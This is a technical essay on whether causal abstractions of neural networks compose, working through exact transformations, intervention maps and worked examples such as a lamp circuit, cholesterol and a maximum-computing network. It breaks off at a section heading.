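# Whether causal abstractions of neural networks compose: exact chains, accumulating error and multi-step explanations

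## What it means for one causal model to abstract another

Causal abstraction is a relation between two causal models of the same system, one detailed and one simpler. The simpler model abstracts the detailed one if it correctly predicts what the detailed one does, both when the system runs undisturbed and when someone changes part of it. Gases are the standard illustration. A litre of gas holds about 10²² molecules, but a physicist who works with temperature and pressure instead still expects to predict correctly what heating does. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, defined when two models agree in this way, and much later work builds on their definition.

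Researchers have since applied the idea to neural networks, where the detailed model is the network and the simpler one is an algorithm that a person can follow. Networks suit the idea well because an experimenter can read and overwrite any activation, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, regard such a match between a network and a readable model as a possible gold standard of interpretability. They also find that the field has no unified formalism and no consensus on which of several related notions fits which situation.

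Neural networks are often explained in stages. Someone simplifies the network, someone else simplifies the result, and people read the last model. The subject here is whether that model still describes the network when each stage describes the one before it quite well.

### A network with four variables

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a mechanism that computes its value from the values of the others. A neural network is a causal model in which the inputs and activations are the variables, and the weights and activation functions define the mechanisms.

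A simple example is a network with two inputs, X1 and X2, each 0 or 1. A single hidden unit adds them, so H = X1 + X2. The output unit subtracts 1 from H and replaces a negative result with 0, so Y = max(0, H − 1). On the input (1, 0), the hidden unit is 1 and the output is 0. On (1, 1), the hidden unit is 2 and the output is 1. The values of X1, X2, H and Y together, (1, 1, 2, 1) in the second case, are called the state of the network, or its solution.

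An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism, usually with a fixed value, and lets the rest of the model run as before. Suppose the input is (1, 0) and we set the hidden unit H to 2. H no longer depends on the inputs, the output is computed from the new value, and the state becomes (1, 0, 2, 1). Feeding the network an input also counts as an intervention on the input variables.

In an interchange intervention, the experimenter takes the new value from another run. When the network runs on the source input (1, 1), H is 2. When it then runs on the base input (1, 0) with H held at 2, the output is 1 instead of 0. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain the technique in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a network that adds three numbers. They hypothesise that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third. If the partial sum comes from the source input (4, 5, 6)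 and the third number from the base input (1, 2, 3), the hypothesised algorithm gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If some place in the network holds the partial sum, then copying the activations there from the source run into the base run must also give 12.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) note in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that the same operation is known in much of the interpretability literature as activation patching or resampling ablation. It has become the usual experimental test of causal abstraction in networks. One advantage is that it inserts only values that the network produces on some input.

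### Two routes to the same state

Suppose somebody claims that the small network detects whether both inputs are on. This claim amounts to a simpler causal model with inputs A1 and A2, a variable B that is true when both inputs are 1, and an output C that copies B.

Comparing the two models requires two maps. The value map, written τ (tau), turns a state of the network into a state of the simple model. In this example, it leaves the inputs unchanged and translates H as "true" if H is at least 2 and Y as "true" if Y is above 0, and each as "false" otherwise. The intervention map, written ω (omega), turns an intervention on the network into one on the simple model. For example, it turns setting H to 2 into setting B to true.

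The simple model is an exact transformation of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(solution of the network under i) = solution of the simple model under ω(i).

The left side of the equation is the result of intervening on the network, running it and translating the outcome. The right side is the result of translating the intervention and then running the simple model under it. The two results must agree on every variable of the simple model, including its output.

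One intervention that passes is i, which sets the inputs to (1, 0) and H to 2. The network's state is then (1, 0, 2, 1), which τ maps to (1, 0, true, true). The corresponding intervention on the simple model, ω(i), sets the inputs to (1, 0) and B to true. Since C copies B, the simple model's state is also (1, 0, true, true).

If we now keep the inputs at (1, 0) and set H to 1.5, the output is 0.5, so the network's state is (1, 0, 1.5, 0.5). Since 1.5 is below 2 and 0.5 is above 0, τ gives (1, 0, false, true). But ω maps the intervention to setting B to false, and the simple model then gives (1, 0, false, false), so the equation fails.

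One repair is to leave the intervention out of ω, because no input makes H equal to 1.5. The other is to change the value map τ so that any H above 1 counts as true, which makes the equation hold for every value of H. Interchange interventions give the same results under both value maps, because H is always 0, 1 or 2 on real inputs. Exactness is therefore always relative to a particular τ and set of interventions.

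This deterministic definition comes from *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025). The original version by Rubenstein and colleagues allows for noise, so it compares probability distributions over states. Both versions require ω to reach every intervention that the simple model allows and to preserve order. If one intervention fixes everything that another fixes and something more, their translations must be related in the same way. Rubenstein and colleagues show that if ω does not preserve order, leaving the detailed model alone can correspond to intervening on the simple one.

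### Total cholesterol

The best-known example of a failed abstraction is total blood cholesterol. Researchers once treated it as a cause of heart disease and put patients on diets to raise or lower it. Some experiments found that higher total cholesterol led to more heart disease, and others found that it led to less. Rubenstein and colleagues attribute the conflict to a bad abstraction, because total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, and the current consensus is that LDL raises the risk of heart disease while HDL lowers it.

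In an example with invented numbers, the risk score is LDL minus HDL, and a patient starts with LDL at 3 and HDL at 2, so the total is 5 and the risk is 1. A diet that raises LDL to 4 brings the total to 6 and the risk to 2. A diet that raises HDL to 3 also brings the total to 6, but lowers the risk to 0. In a model whose only cause is the total, both diets translate into the same intervention, "set the total to 6". Whatever mechanism the model uses for the risk, it can return only one value for that intervention, so it can't satisfy the equation, which requires 2 for the first diet and 0 for the second.

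A model that treats total cholesterol as a cause of disease fails only when it has to cover both LDL and HDL diets. A researcher who tries only LDL diets will find that the risk is always the total minus 4, while one who tries only HDL diets will find that it is always 6 minus the total. Each model is exact for the diets its author tried, but the first implies that people should lower their total cholesterol and the second that they should raise it.

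Sums can be suitable variables in some cases. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that in a linear model, a group of causes and a group of effects can be replaced by their averages if every cause has the same total influence on the effects. LDL and HDL fail this condition in the example because their influences are +1 and −1. More generally, Beckers and Halpern (2018) warn in *Abstracting Causal Models* against merging variables into their sum when settings with equal sums lead to different outcomes.

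### Alignments and constructive abstraction

A weakness of exact transformation is that τ and ω can be chosen separately. Beckers and Halpern give an example with two models, each with two binary variables. In one model the first variable causes the second, which copies it. In the other, neither variable affects the other. The only allowed interventions on the copying model set the first variable, and the only allowed interventions on the unconnected model set both variables to the same value. τ is the identity, and ω pairs "set the first to 1" with "set both to 1", and likewise for 0. Every allowed intervention then leads to matching states, so each model is an exact transformation of the other, even though only one contains a causal link.

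They fix this by letting τ determine ω. If τ leaves states unchanged, then ω must map setting the first variable to setting the first variable, which rules out the example. They also require that every state of the simple model correspond, under τ, to at least one state of the detailed model.

The useful special case for networks is constructive abstraction, in which each high-level variable stands for its own separate group of low-level variables. An alignment assigns every low-level variable either to one of these groups or to a leftover group that corresponds to no high-level variable. It also gives each high-level variable a value map from the states of its group to its own values. The alignment determines both τ and ω, with ω defined only for interventions that set whole groups. If the equation holds for these maps, the high-level model is a constructive abstraction. Beckers and Halpern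 require the value maps to be defined for every low-level value, whereas Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues allow partial maps, so a value such as H = 1.5 may have no high-level counterpart.

Geiger, Harding and Icard work through a network of thirteen variables with weights set by hand: four inputs, two layers of four hidden units and an output. The task is to decide whether two pairs of inputs are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm has seven variables, which are the four inputs, a variable for each pair that records whether it matches, and the verdict. In the first hidden layer, one unit holds the positive part of x1 − x2 and another holds the positive part of x2 − x1. Both are 0 when x1 and x2 match, and exactly one is positive when they differ, so the value map for "the first pair matches" only checks whether the two units are equal. The other two units do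 the same for the second pair. The second hidden layer goes into the leftover group.

Geiger, Harding and Icard report that, for a network that learned this task from data, researchers found no constructive abstraction in terms of groups of neurons. The researchers did find one after rotating the space of a hidden layer's activations, so that each new variable mixes many neurons. Geiger, Harding and Icard include this kind of step in their account of what it is for a system to implement an algorithm, which first translates the system into new variables without losing information and then abstracts. However, *Causal Mechanism Reduction* repeats a warning from recent critiques that, when the translation uses sufficiently flexible nonlinear maps, a high score on interchange interventions can be uninformative even for a randomly initialised network.

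*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) searches only a restricted set of replacements for a network's mechanisms, then checks the reduced model with interchange interventions.

### Explaining a network in several steps

Three basic operations simplify a causal model. Marginalization drops variables and links their causes directly to their effects. Variable merge joins several variables into one, whose value is the combination of theirs. Value merge treats several values of a variable as the same. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that every alignment breaks down into these operations, and they apply them in sequence to bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly passing through it and swapping neighbours that are out of order. Their most detailed model has variables for every comparison and every value carried along during a pass. Marginalizing these leaves the successive states of the list.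 A variable merge then combines each position's later states into one variable, and a value merge keeps only the value on which those states settle. The final model maps an unsorted list to a sorted one without representing the steps in between.

Each step in such a chain is called a link, and the direct step from the first model to the last is called the composite. For bubble sort, one can check every link and the composite on paper. For a large network, people usually check each model against its neighbour and assume that the composite holds, which raises three different questions.

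Rubenstein and colleagues proved that exact transformations compose, so if every link satisfies the equation perfectly, the composite should too. But as the cholesterol diets suggest, a link may be exact only for the interventions its author had in mind, and the next link may need different ones.

Links between trained networks and algorithms are rarely exact, so researchers measure the distance between the two sides of the equation, called the abstraction error. They do not all measure the same thing. *Parasite Features* (2026) defines constructive abstraction by whether the network and the algorithm give the same output for every pair of base and source inputs, which leaves the other variables out of the comparison. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes a model's accuracy under interchange interventions as a graded measure of faithfulness, the degree to which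 an explanation describes what actually produces the network's behaviour. If two links have small errors on different measures, it is not obvious that those errors can be combined into an error for the whole chain.

It is harder to say whether a good explanation of a good explanation is also a good explanation of the network, because people want more from an explanation than a low error. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that matches the pair-comparing algorithm except on one input, where it wrongly treats two different objects as the same. A more complicated algorithm that includes the mistake would match the network perfectly, and on their definition that is the algorithm the network strictly implements. Yet they grant that the clean algorithm may explain more, perhaps because it is simpler, or because the larger system around the network treats the odd answer as an error. Suppose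 a researcher accepts the clean algorithm for that reason and somebody else then simplifies it further. Only a test against the network can then reveal the mistake, because the clean algorithm doesn't contain it.

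## Three exact models in a row: why exact abstractions compose

A chain of abstractions is simplest when every link is exact. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that if a middle model is an exact transformation of a low-level model, and a high-level model is an exact transformation of the middle one, then the high-level model is also an exact transformation of the low-level one. The combined value map applies the first link's value map and then the second's. The proof is short, but it requires both links to use the same middle model with the same interventions on it, a condition that is easy to overlook.

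### Translating twice

Let τ1 and ω1 be the value map and intervention map from the low-level model to the middle one, and let τ2 and ω2 be those from the middle model to the high-level one. Suppose we apply an intervention i to the low-level model, let it run and translate the resulting state twice. Since the first link is exact, τ1 gives the state that the middle model reaches under ω1(i). Since the second link is exact, τ2 turns that state into the one that the high-level model reaches under ω2(ω1(i)). Written out,

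τ2(τ1(solution of the low-level model under i))
= τ2(solution of the middle model under ω1(i))
= solution of the high-level model under ω2(ω1(i)).

Equating the first and last lines gives the equation for an exact transformation, with τ1 followed by τ2 as the value map and ω1 followed by ω2 as the intervention map. The same argument holds for models with noise, because applying τ1 and then τ2 to every possible state gives the same distribution as applying the combined map once.

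The definition also requires the combined intervention map to be surjective (to reach every high-level intervention) and to preserve order. The map is surjective because ω2 maps some middle intervention to each high-level intervention, and ω1 maps some low-level intervention to that middle one. It preserves order because ω1 and ω2 both do. If a low-level intervention j fixes everything that i fixes and something more, then ω1(j) fixes at least everything that ω1(i) fixes, and ω2 preserves this relation.

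The lemma also covers longer chains, since one can combine the first two links, then combine the result with the third, and so on. Rubenstein and colleagues use it this way to show that a modeller can drop a whole set of variables on which nothing else depends. They prove the result for a single variable, then apply the lemma repeatedly to extend it to the whole set.

### Why the intervention map must be surjective and preserve order

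The definition includes surjectivity and order, although the chain of equalities above uses neither. Surjectivity ensures that if each low-level intervention corresponds to a physical action, such as heating a gas, then each high-level intervention also corresponds to at least one physical action. Without surjectivity, the high-level model could include interventions that match nothing in the low-level model, and its predictions for them could be anything.

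Order matters because people often intervene in steps. In one of Rubenstein and colleagues' examples, the low-level model has a variable X1 that varies at random, a variable X2 that always equals −X1, and a variable X3 that adds the two together with some noise. The high-level model replaces X1 and X2 with their sum. When nobody intervenes on the low-level model, the sum is always 0, as it would be if someone had set it to 0 in the high-level model. Setting X2 to 0 makes the sum vary as X1 does, which is how it varies in the high-level model when nobody intervenes. An ω that pairs the cases in this way satisfies the equation for every allowed intervention, but it pairs the low-level model without an intervention with the high-level model under one.

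Requiring that "no intervention" translate into "no intervention" would rule out this example but not the next, in which X1 is always 1 and X2 varies at random. Setting X2 to 0 makes the sum 1, so ω maps it to "set the sum to 1". Setting both variables to 0 maps to "set the sum to 0". In the low-level model, someone who has set X2 to 0 can then also set X1 to 0, but in the high-level model they would first have to undo the intervention that set the sum to 1. The equation holds again, even though the two models allow different sequences of interventions.

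### A dial, a gauge and a lamp

A small chain illustrates the lemma. The low-level model describes a dial X with the settings 0, 1, 2 and 3, a gauge Y that shows the dial's setting (Y = X), and a lamp Z that lights up if the gauge shows at least 2 (Z = 1 if Y ≥ 2, and 0 otherwise). The dial is at 0 unless someone turns it.

The middle model halves the dial and gauge values and rounds down, so 0 and 1 become 0, while 2 and 3 become 1. Its mechanisms are Y = X and Z = Y. The high-level model has only a dial and a lamp, with Z = X.

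The halving link covers every way of fixing some of the three variables. Its intervention map halves the values given to the dial and the gauge and keeps the lamp's value unchanged. We can check the link one mechanism at a time. If the gauge is left alone, it equals the dial, and the two are still equal after halving. If the lamp is left alone, it is 1 when the gauge shows 2 or 3, which are the values that halve to 1. Fixed values agree because of how the map is defined. The equation therefore holds for all 75 interventions. The dial and the gauge each have five options (four settings, or being left alone), and the lamp has three.

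The dropping link covers only the interventions on the middle model that do not set the gauge, and it carries them over unchanged. Under these interventions, the gauge copies the dial, and the lamp copies the gauge unless someone has fixed the lamp, so Z = X gives the right answer. Rubenstein and colleagues proved the general result. In a model without causal loops, a modeller can drop any variable that no allowed intervention sets, as long as its mechanism is substituted into those of the variables that depend on it.

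Here are some interventions followed through the whole chain:

| Low-level intervention | Low-level state (X, Y, Z) | Middle state (X, Y, Z) | High-level state (X, Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Set X to 1 | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Set X to 3 | (3, 3, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Set X to 3 and Z to 0 | (3, 3, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Set Y to 2 | (0, 2, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | Not covered |

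In the first four rows, translating the low-level state twice gives the same result as translating the intervention twice and running the high-level model. For example, "set X to 3" becomes "set X to 1" in the middle model and stays the same in the high-level model, where the lamp copies the dial and the state is (1, 1). The composite covers the 15 low-level interventions that don't set the gauge, and their translations include all nine interventions on the high-level model.

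The dropping link has to leave out at least one of two interventions: the last row, "set the gauge to 1", or the larger intervention that also switches the lamp off by hand. Translating the first as "set the lamp to 1" gives the right state, (0, 1). But because ω must preserve order, the translation of the larger intervention would then also have to include "set the lamp to 1", although the lamp is off.

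### Two links with different middle interventions

The composite does not cover the 60 low-level interventions that touch the gauge, even though the halving link handles them perfectly. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), the source of the deterministic definition used here, allows for this. Its maps may be partial, so it restates the lemma with the condition that the composed maps must all be defined. The composite then covers a low-level intervention only if the first link translates it into a middle intervention that the second link also covers.

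Gaps in the value maps cause no further problems. Geiger and colleagues count the equation as false if a solution has no translation. So if the second link is exact for a middle intervention, τ2 must be defined for the resulting state, and the composite can translate it too. The only remaining check is whether the interventions match up.

Rubenstein and colleagues include the set of allowed interventions in the model. If two links allow different interventions in the middle, their middle models differ even when every mechanism is the same, so the lemma doesn't apply. This is easy to miss because people tend to identify a model by its mechanisms.

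Suppose a researcher tests the halving link only by turning the dial, and writes down a middle model in which the lamp copies the dial instead of the gauge. Y = X as before, but now Z = X. The link is exact on every test the researcher ran, because the gauge always agrees with the dial as long as nobody touches the gauge.

A second researcher uses this middle model to study what the gauge does. Setting the gauge to 1 while the dial is 0 gives the state (0, 1, 0), with the lamp still off. The researcher drops the dial and keeps a high-level model of the gauge and the lamp, in which both are 0 unless someone sets them. This link is also exact for interventions on the gauge. In the high-level model, the gauge has no effect on the lamp.

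In the low-level model, only the gauge controls the lamp. Setting the gauge to 2 gives (0, 2, 1), which translates into a gauge at 1 and a lamp at 1, but the high-level model gives a gauge at 1 and a lamp at 0. The conclusion is therefore wrong even though both links are exact. The lemma still holds, because the only intervention that passes through both links is "do nothing". Together, the links establish only that the lamp is off when there is no intervention.

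The first link needed another test. Setting the low-level gauge to 2 and translating the result gives (0, 1, 1), whereas the middle model with its gauge set to 1 gives (0, 1, 0). More tests of the second link would not have helped, since that link describes the middle model correctly. So before relying on an intervention in the middle model, one has to check that the first link covers it.

### Holding for every distribution

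The miswired lamp passed because the first researcher tried so few interventions. Beckers and Halpern give an extreme example. They take two unrelated models, allow no interventions on either, and give each a single possible background condition, so each can only ever be in one state. A value map that sends every state of one model to the actual state of the other then makes each an exact transformation of the other.

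Their first remedy is to require a uniform transformation. For every probability distribution over the low-level model's background conditions, there must be a distribution for the high-level model that makes the transformation exact with the same intervention map and value map. The two unrelated models fail this test.

Beckers and Halpern state that uniform transformations compose and leave the proof to the reader as easy to check. For any distribution on the low-level model, the first link gives a matching distribution on the middle model. The second link works for every middle distribution, including this one, so it gives a matching distribution on the high-level model. Both links are exact for these distributions, so their composition is exact by Rubenstein and colleagues' lemma.

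This removes a condition on ordinary exact transformations. If one team establishes the first link under one distribution of the middle model's noise, and another team establishes the second link under a different one, the lemma does not apply to the chain. With uniform transformations, the teams don't need to agree on the noise, but they still need to agree on the allowed interventions, because uniformity doesn't determine them. The lamp example contains no noise, so requiring uniformity would not have revealed the mistake.

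### When a link adds variables

Allowing every intervention is one way to avoid disagreements about which ones are allowed. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (Buchholz, Park and Schölkopf, 2024) does this in a framework without mechanisms. A causal space consists of a probability distribution over some variables and a rule for each subset of them, which gives the distribution that results from setting that subset to particular values.

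A transformation from one causal space to another assigns each source variable to a target variable and translates states, possibly with some randomness. The translated value of a target variable may depend only on the source variables assigned to it. Intervening and then translating must give the same distribution as translating and then intervening, for every set of target variables that each have at least one source variable assigned to them. The assignment determines which interventions correspond, so there is no separate ω to choose.

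A transformation is an abstraction if every target variable has at least one source variable assigned to it. The framework also permits inclusions, which embed a system in one with additional variables. Buchholz and colleagues prove that two transformations compose if the first is an abstraction, and give an example to show that this condition is necessary.

In the example, X1 and X2 are independent and normally distributed, and Y is their sum plus noise. X1, X2 and the noise each have variance 1. The first space contains only X1 and Y. An inclusion adds X2, and an abstraction then replaces X1 and X2 with their sum S. Although each step is a valid transformation, their composition is not.

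The problem arises when the inclusion fills in a value for X2, which the first space lacks. It draws the value from the distribution of X2 given X1 and Y, which has mean (Y − X1)/2. The abstraction then adds X1, so the mean of S is (Y + X1)/2. If X1 is 0, S averages 0 when Y is 0 and 2 when Y is 4. So S depends on Y, even though X1 is the only variable assigned to S. Setting X1 also doesn't amount to setting S, because X2 contributes to S too.

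As in the lamp example, more or less, the abstraction relies on setting X1 and X2 together in the middle space, but the inclusion provides no counterpart in the first space for setting X2. If the first step is an abstraction, every middle variable comes from something in the first space, so no counterpart can be missing. A chain that only simplifies a network automatically meets this condition, but one that adds variables, for instance to represent a cause that an earlier model left out, may not.

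Fewer transformations qualify when every intervention is allowed. Buchholz and colleagues describe their consistency condition as quite restrictive. Their own example of an abstraction, which reduces four variables to two, depends crucially on all the distributions being normal.

### Abstractions as arrows

Two recent accounts use category theory, which studies objects and the arrows between them. In a category, an arrow from A to B and an arrow from B to C always combine into an arrow from A to C. If causal models and abstractions form a category, with the models as objects and the abstractions as arrows, then chains of abstractions compose by definition.

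Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, define abstraction so that composition follows directly. For each high-level mechanism, which determines one variable from the variables it depends on, running the corresponding part of the low-level model and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the inputs and running the high-level mechanism. When two links meet this condition, one can join them mechanism by mechanism, just as the lemma joins whole models. The same definition covers deterministic and random models, with discrete or continuous variables.

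The definition assumes that the causal graph has no loops. It also limits how the graph may change. A modeller can merge variables, or delete a variable and connect its causes to its effects, but can't delete a common cause of two others. Englberger and Dhami leave open whether Rubenstein and colleagues' exact transformations fit into the framework. Lorenz and Tull argue that the definition needs correcting and that the corrected version describes a stricter form of constructive abstraction, in which each mechanism has to match separately.

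Lorenz and Tull's own account is broader. They replace interventions with queries, which are questions put to a model, such as how the output is distributed for a given input when a certain variable is held fixed. An upward abstraction translates low-level queries into high-level ones, as ω does, and may leave some low-level queries untranslated. A downward abstraction translates every high-level query into a low-level one. Exact transformations are upward abstractions, while constructive abstractions are most naturally seen as downward ones. Lorenz and Tull prove that upward abstractions compose with each other, as do downward ones.

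Each model here also comes with a set of queries, and both links must use the same set for the middle model. The general definition of an upward abstraction requires surjectivity but not order preservation, so composition alone does not rule out the odd pairings in Rubenstein and colleagues' examples.

The direction of the maps also affects how easily a gap goes unnoticed. With upward maps, the first researcher in the lamp example can leave out the gauge and still have a valid link to a middle model with fewer queries. With downward maps, if the middle model includes the query "what happens if the gauge is set to 1?", the link must include a corresponding low-level query. The obvious candidates are setting the low-level gauge to 2 or to 3, and either would show that the lamp is wired to the wrong part.

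## A network that computes a maximum: dropping, merging and coarsening in sequence

The chain of the dial, the gauge and the lamp used a value merge to halve some values and then a marginalization to drop a variable. Geiger and colleagues apply these two operations and the third basic one, variable merge, to a small network that returns the larger of two numbers. Marginalization and variable merge are exact on this network. The value merge gives the right result for every input but fails under interventions on the hidden units, although they present the final model as a constructive abstraction.

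### Building an alignment in steps

One marginalization, one variable merge and one value merge, in that order, are enough to build any alignment. The marginalization drops the leftover group. The variable merge turns each remaining group into a single variable whose value is the list of its members' values. The value merge then applies each group's value map to these lists, which produces the desired alignment. This construction is the whole proof of Proposition 40 in Geiger and colleagues.

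The proof relies on a rule for combining two alignments into one. Suppose the first alignment maps a detailed model to a middle model, and the second maps the middle model to a high-level one. In the combined alignment, each high-level variable's group contains all the detailed variables that belong to its middle variables. The leftover group contains the detailed variables that the first alignment drops, plus those that belong to any middle variable the second drops. The combined value map translates detailed values into middle values and then into high-level values. For example, if the first alignment merges two units into a pair and the second merges that pair with a third unit, the final group has three members. If the second alignment drops the pair instead, both units join the leftover group.

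This rule concerns only variables and values, not mechanisms, so two alignments can be combined even if no model makes either of them exact. Similarly, the proposition guarantees that the maps break down into steps, but not that an exact model exists after each step. Whether one exists depends on what the network computes.

### Dropping one unit and merging two others

The network takes two positive numbers, X1 and X2, and has three hidden units. Y1 holds the positive part of X1 − X2, Y2 holds the positive part of X2 − X1, and Y3 holds the sum X1 + X2. The output Z is half the total of the hidden units. On the input (3, 1), the hidden units are 2, 0 and 4, so the output is 3. On (2, 6), they are 0, 4 and 8, so the output is 6. Z always equals the larger input because the larger of two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them.

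Marginalization drops Y3 and connects the inputs directly to the output unit, so Z = ½(Y1 + Y2 + X1 + X2). The new model is exact for every intervention on the five remaining variables, because Y3 always equals X1 + X2 unless an intervention sets it.

Merging Y1 and Y2 gives one variable, Y\*, whose values are pairs of numbers. This step is also exact, since it only regroups the equations. However, an intervention on the merged model has to set both units or neither, so setting Y1 to 5 while Y2 runs as usual has no counterpart there.

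Both steps are exact in any network without loops, under these limits on the interventions. With this order of steps, whether the final model is an abstraction therefore depends on the value merge. If the value merge fails for some intervention on the merged model, the composite fails too, because every intervention on the merged model has a counterpart in the network.

### Reducing two numbers to one bit

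Merging values often improves a model. Geiger and colleagues cite the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. It would be misleading to say that a crimson target makes the bird peck, because the bird would peck at a scarlet one too. A model of the bird can merge the shades into "red" and still predict the pecking.

In the maximum network, Geiger and colleagues merge the values of Y\* into a single bit, which is 1 if X1 is at least X2 and 0 otherwise. Their final model outputs X1 if Y\* is 1 and X2 if Y\* is 0. This algorithm is easy to understand because it just compares the two numbers and picks the larger one.

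As printed, the value map returns 1 whenever Y1 is at least 0, but Y1 is never negative, so the bit would always be 1. The condition should be that Y1 is greater than 0. The bit is then 0 on a tie such as (2, 2), so the final model's comparison must also give 0 for ties. This doesn't affect the output, since both numbers are the same.

With these corrections, the final model agrees with the network on every input, but the two can still disagree under intervention. Suppose we run the network on (3, 1) while holding Y1 and Y2 at 5 and 0, their values on (7, 2). Y3 is still 4, so the network outputs (5 + 0 + 4)/2 = 4.5. The value map turns (5, 0) into 1, so the final model picks the first input and outputs 3.

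The table shows the output of each model for this intervention and some others:

| Intervention | Network | Y3 dropped | Y1 and Y2 merged | Values merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (3, 1) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Input (2, 6) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Input (3, 1), Y1 and Y2 from (7, 2) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Input (3, 1), Y1 and Y2 from (1, 3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Input (3, 1), only Y1 set to 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | Not covered | Not covered |
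| Input (3, 1), Y3 set to 0 | 1 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

In the fourth row, Y1 and Y2 change from 2 and 0 to 0 and 2. The network's output stays at 3 because the output unit only adds them up. The final model switches to the second input and gives 1. So the network contains information about which number is larger, but doesn't use it to choose between them.

These disagreements are common. After an interchange intervention on Y1 and Y2, the network and the final model give the same output only if X1 − X2 is the same for the base and source inputs. Y1 and Y2 depend only on this difference, so in those cases the intervention leaves their values unchanged. If the inputs are whole numbers from 1 to 10, the outputs agree for only 670 of the 10,000 pairs of base and source inputs. The gap between the outputs can also be arbitrarily large. For example, if Y1 and Y2 take their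 values from the source input (1001, 1), the network gives 502 on the base input (3, 1), while the final model still gives 3.

### What a repair costs

A high-level model can have suitable variables and be wrong only in a mechanism. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) gives an invented example of a cancer drug taken in two doses. The high-level model replaces the doses with one treatment variable, which is 1 if a patient takes both. About 85% of the patients who take both doses recover, but wealthy patients are more likely to take both, and the drug helps only them. If everyone had to take both doses, 50% would recover. A model that uses 85% as the effect of treatment matches all the observations but gives the wrong recovery rate under intervention. Another model with the same variables matches the observations and also gives the correct rate under intervention.

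The bit in the maximum network can't be corrected this way. The value map turns both (2, 0) and (5, 0) into 1. When the inputs are 3 and 1, the output should be 3 for (2, 0) and 4.5 for (5, 0), and as with total cholesterol, no mechanism can return both.

Xia and Bareinboim express this requirement as the abstract invariance condition. If two low-level states have the same translation, each group's mechanisms must produce results from them that also have the same translation. They prove that, for models without loops whose variables have finitely many values, a fully consistent high-level model exists exactly when the low-level model, or another with the same observational, interventional and counterfactual distributions, meets the condition. One can then build the high-level mechanisms by choosing any low-level values with the right translation, running the low-level mechanisms on them and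 translating the results. The condition ensures that the translated results are the same whichever values are chosen.

They apply the condition to a version of the cholesterol example in which LDL and HDL are each either high or low. The risk of heart disease is 90% if only LDL is high and 10% if only HDL is high, but the total is the same in both cases. Replacing the total with the difference LDL − HDL solves the problem in this simple model, because the difference separates these two cases and merges only "both high" and "both low", which carry the same risk.

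A similar repair works for the maximum network. Its output depends on Y1 and Y2 only through their sum, so we can merge pairs that have the same sum. The merged variable G is the gap between the two inputs, and the output is ½(X1 + X2 + G). The new model is exact for every intervention on the inputs, G and the output. No coarser merge works as long as Z keeps all its values, because different sums lead to different outputs.

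The repaired model keeps the size of the gap and discards which number is larger, whereas the bit did the opposite. The new explanation is less convenient because a variable with infinitely many values replaces the bit, and the algorithm changes from "pick the larger number" to "take the average and add half the gap".

Keeping the bit and excluding interventions on it takes less effort. The value map must include (5, 0), because this pair occurs on a real input, whereas the value 1.5 in the first example network could be left out. But the intervention map can be limited to the inputs and the output. The final model is then an exact transformation of the network, though no longer a constructive abstraction. However, these interventions don't test whether the comparison controls the output. A model with the same bit, but whose output is the maximum computed directly from the inputs, would pass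 the same tests.

### Interventions on dropped variables

In the last row of the table, setting Y3 to 0 lowers the network's output from 3 to 1. The marginalized model has no Y3, so it isn't obvious which of its interventions should count as the counterpart of this one.

Beckers and Halpern have a general rule for matching low-level interventions to high-level ones. They translate all the low-level states compatible with an intervention. If the result is exactly the set of states compatible with some high-level intervention, that intervention is the counterpart. Setting Y3 to 0 does not restrict the other variables, so every state of the marginalized model remains possible. The same is true without any intervention, so the rule translates "set Y3 to 0" into "no intervention". Likewise, it translates "set the inputs to (3, 1) and Y3 to 0" into "set the inputs to (3, 1)". The marginalized model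 then gives 3, but the network gives 1.

Their definition of constructive abstraction covers every intervention that has a counterpart under this rule. Taken literally, it allows a modeller to drop a variable only if setting it never affects the variables that remain. This excludes Y3 and any other hidden unit that influences the output. Beckers and Halpern nevertheless describe all of Rubenstein and colleagues' applications, including marginalization, as constructive abstractions. That description is correct for marginalizing a variable on which nothing depends, but not one that passes an effect on to other variables.

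Geiger and colleagues avoid the problem by defining ω only for interventions that set whole groups and leave the dropped variables alone. This lets them drop Y3, but the marginalized model then doesn't predict what happens when someone switches Y3 off. In a long chain, these gaps accumulate along with the leftover group, and no later step can fill them. To learn what the dropped variables do, an experimenter has to test them separately in the network.

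The same difficulty can arise even when no variable is dropped. In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, the low-level model describes an object by its speed, height and mass, and the high-level model describes it by its kinetic and potential energy. Whatever the mass is, a suitable speed and height can produce any pair of energies, so the rule translates an intervention on the mass alone into no high-level intervention. But if the speed and height stay the same, doubling the mass doubles both energies. Beckers and Halpern solve this by allowing only low-level interventions that set all three variables or none.

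Excluding interventions also explains why dropping a variable isn't the same as merging all its values into one. Suppose X is 0 or 1, and is 0 unless someone sets it, while Y = X + 2. If we merge the two values of X, setting X to 0 and setting X to 1 become the same high-level intervention. Since Y is 2 in one case and 3 in the other, no high-level mechanism can give the right value of Y in both cases. A mechanism that accepts any value of Y that X could produce would allow both 2 and 3 even when nobody intervenes, although Y is then always 2.

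If we drop X instead, the remaining model is just Y = 2. It is exact because ω no longer covers the interventions on X that would contradict it. Such a model would be of little use for a neural network, where X might be an input that changes from run to run.

### An exact composite with a failed link

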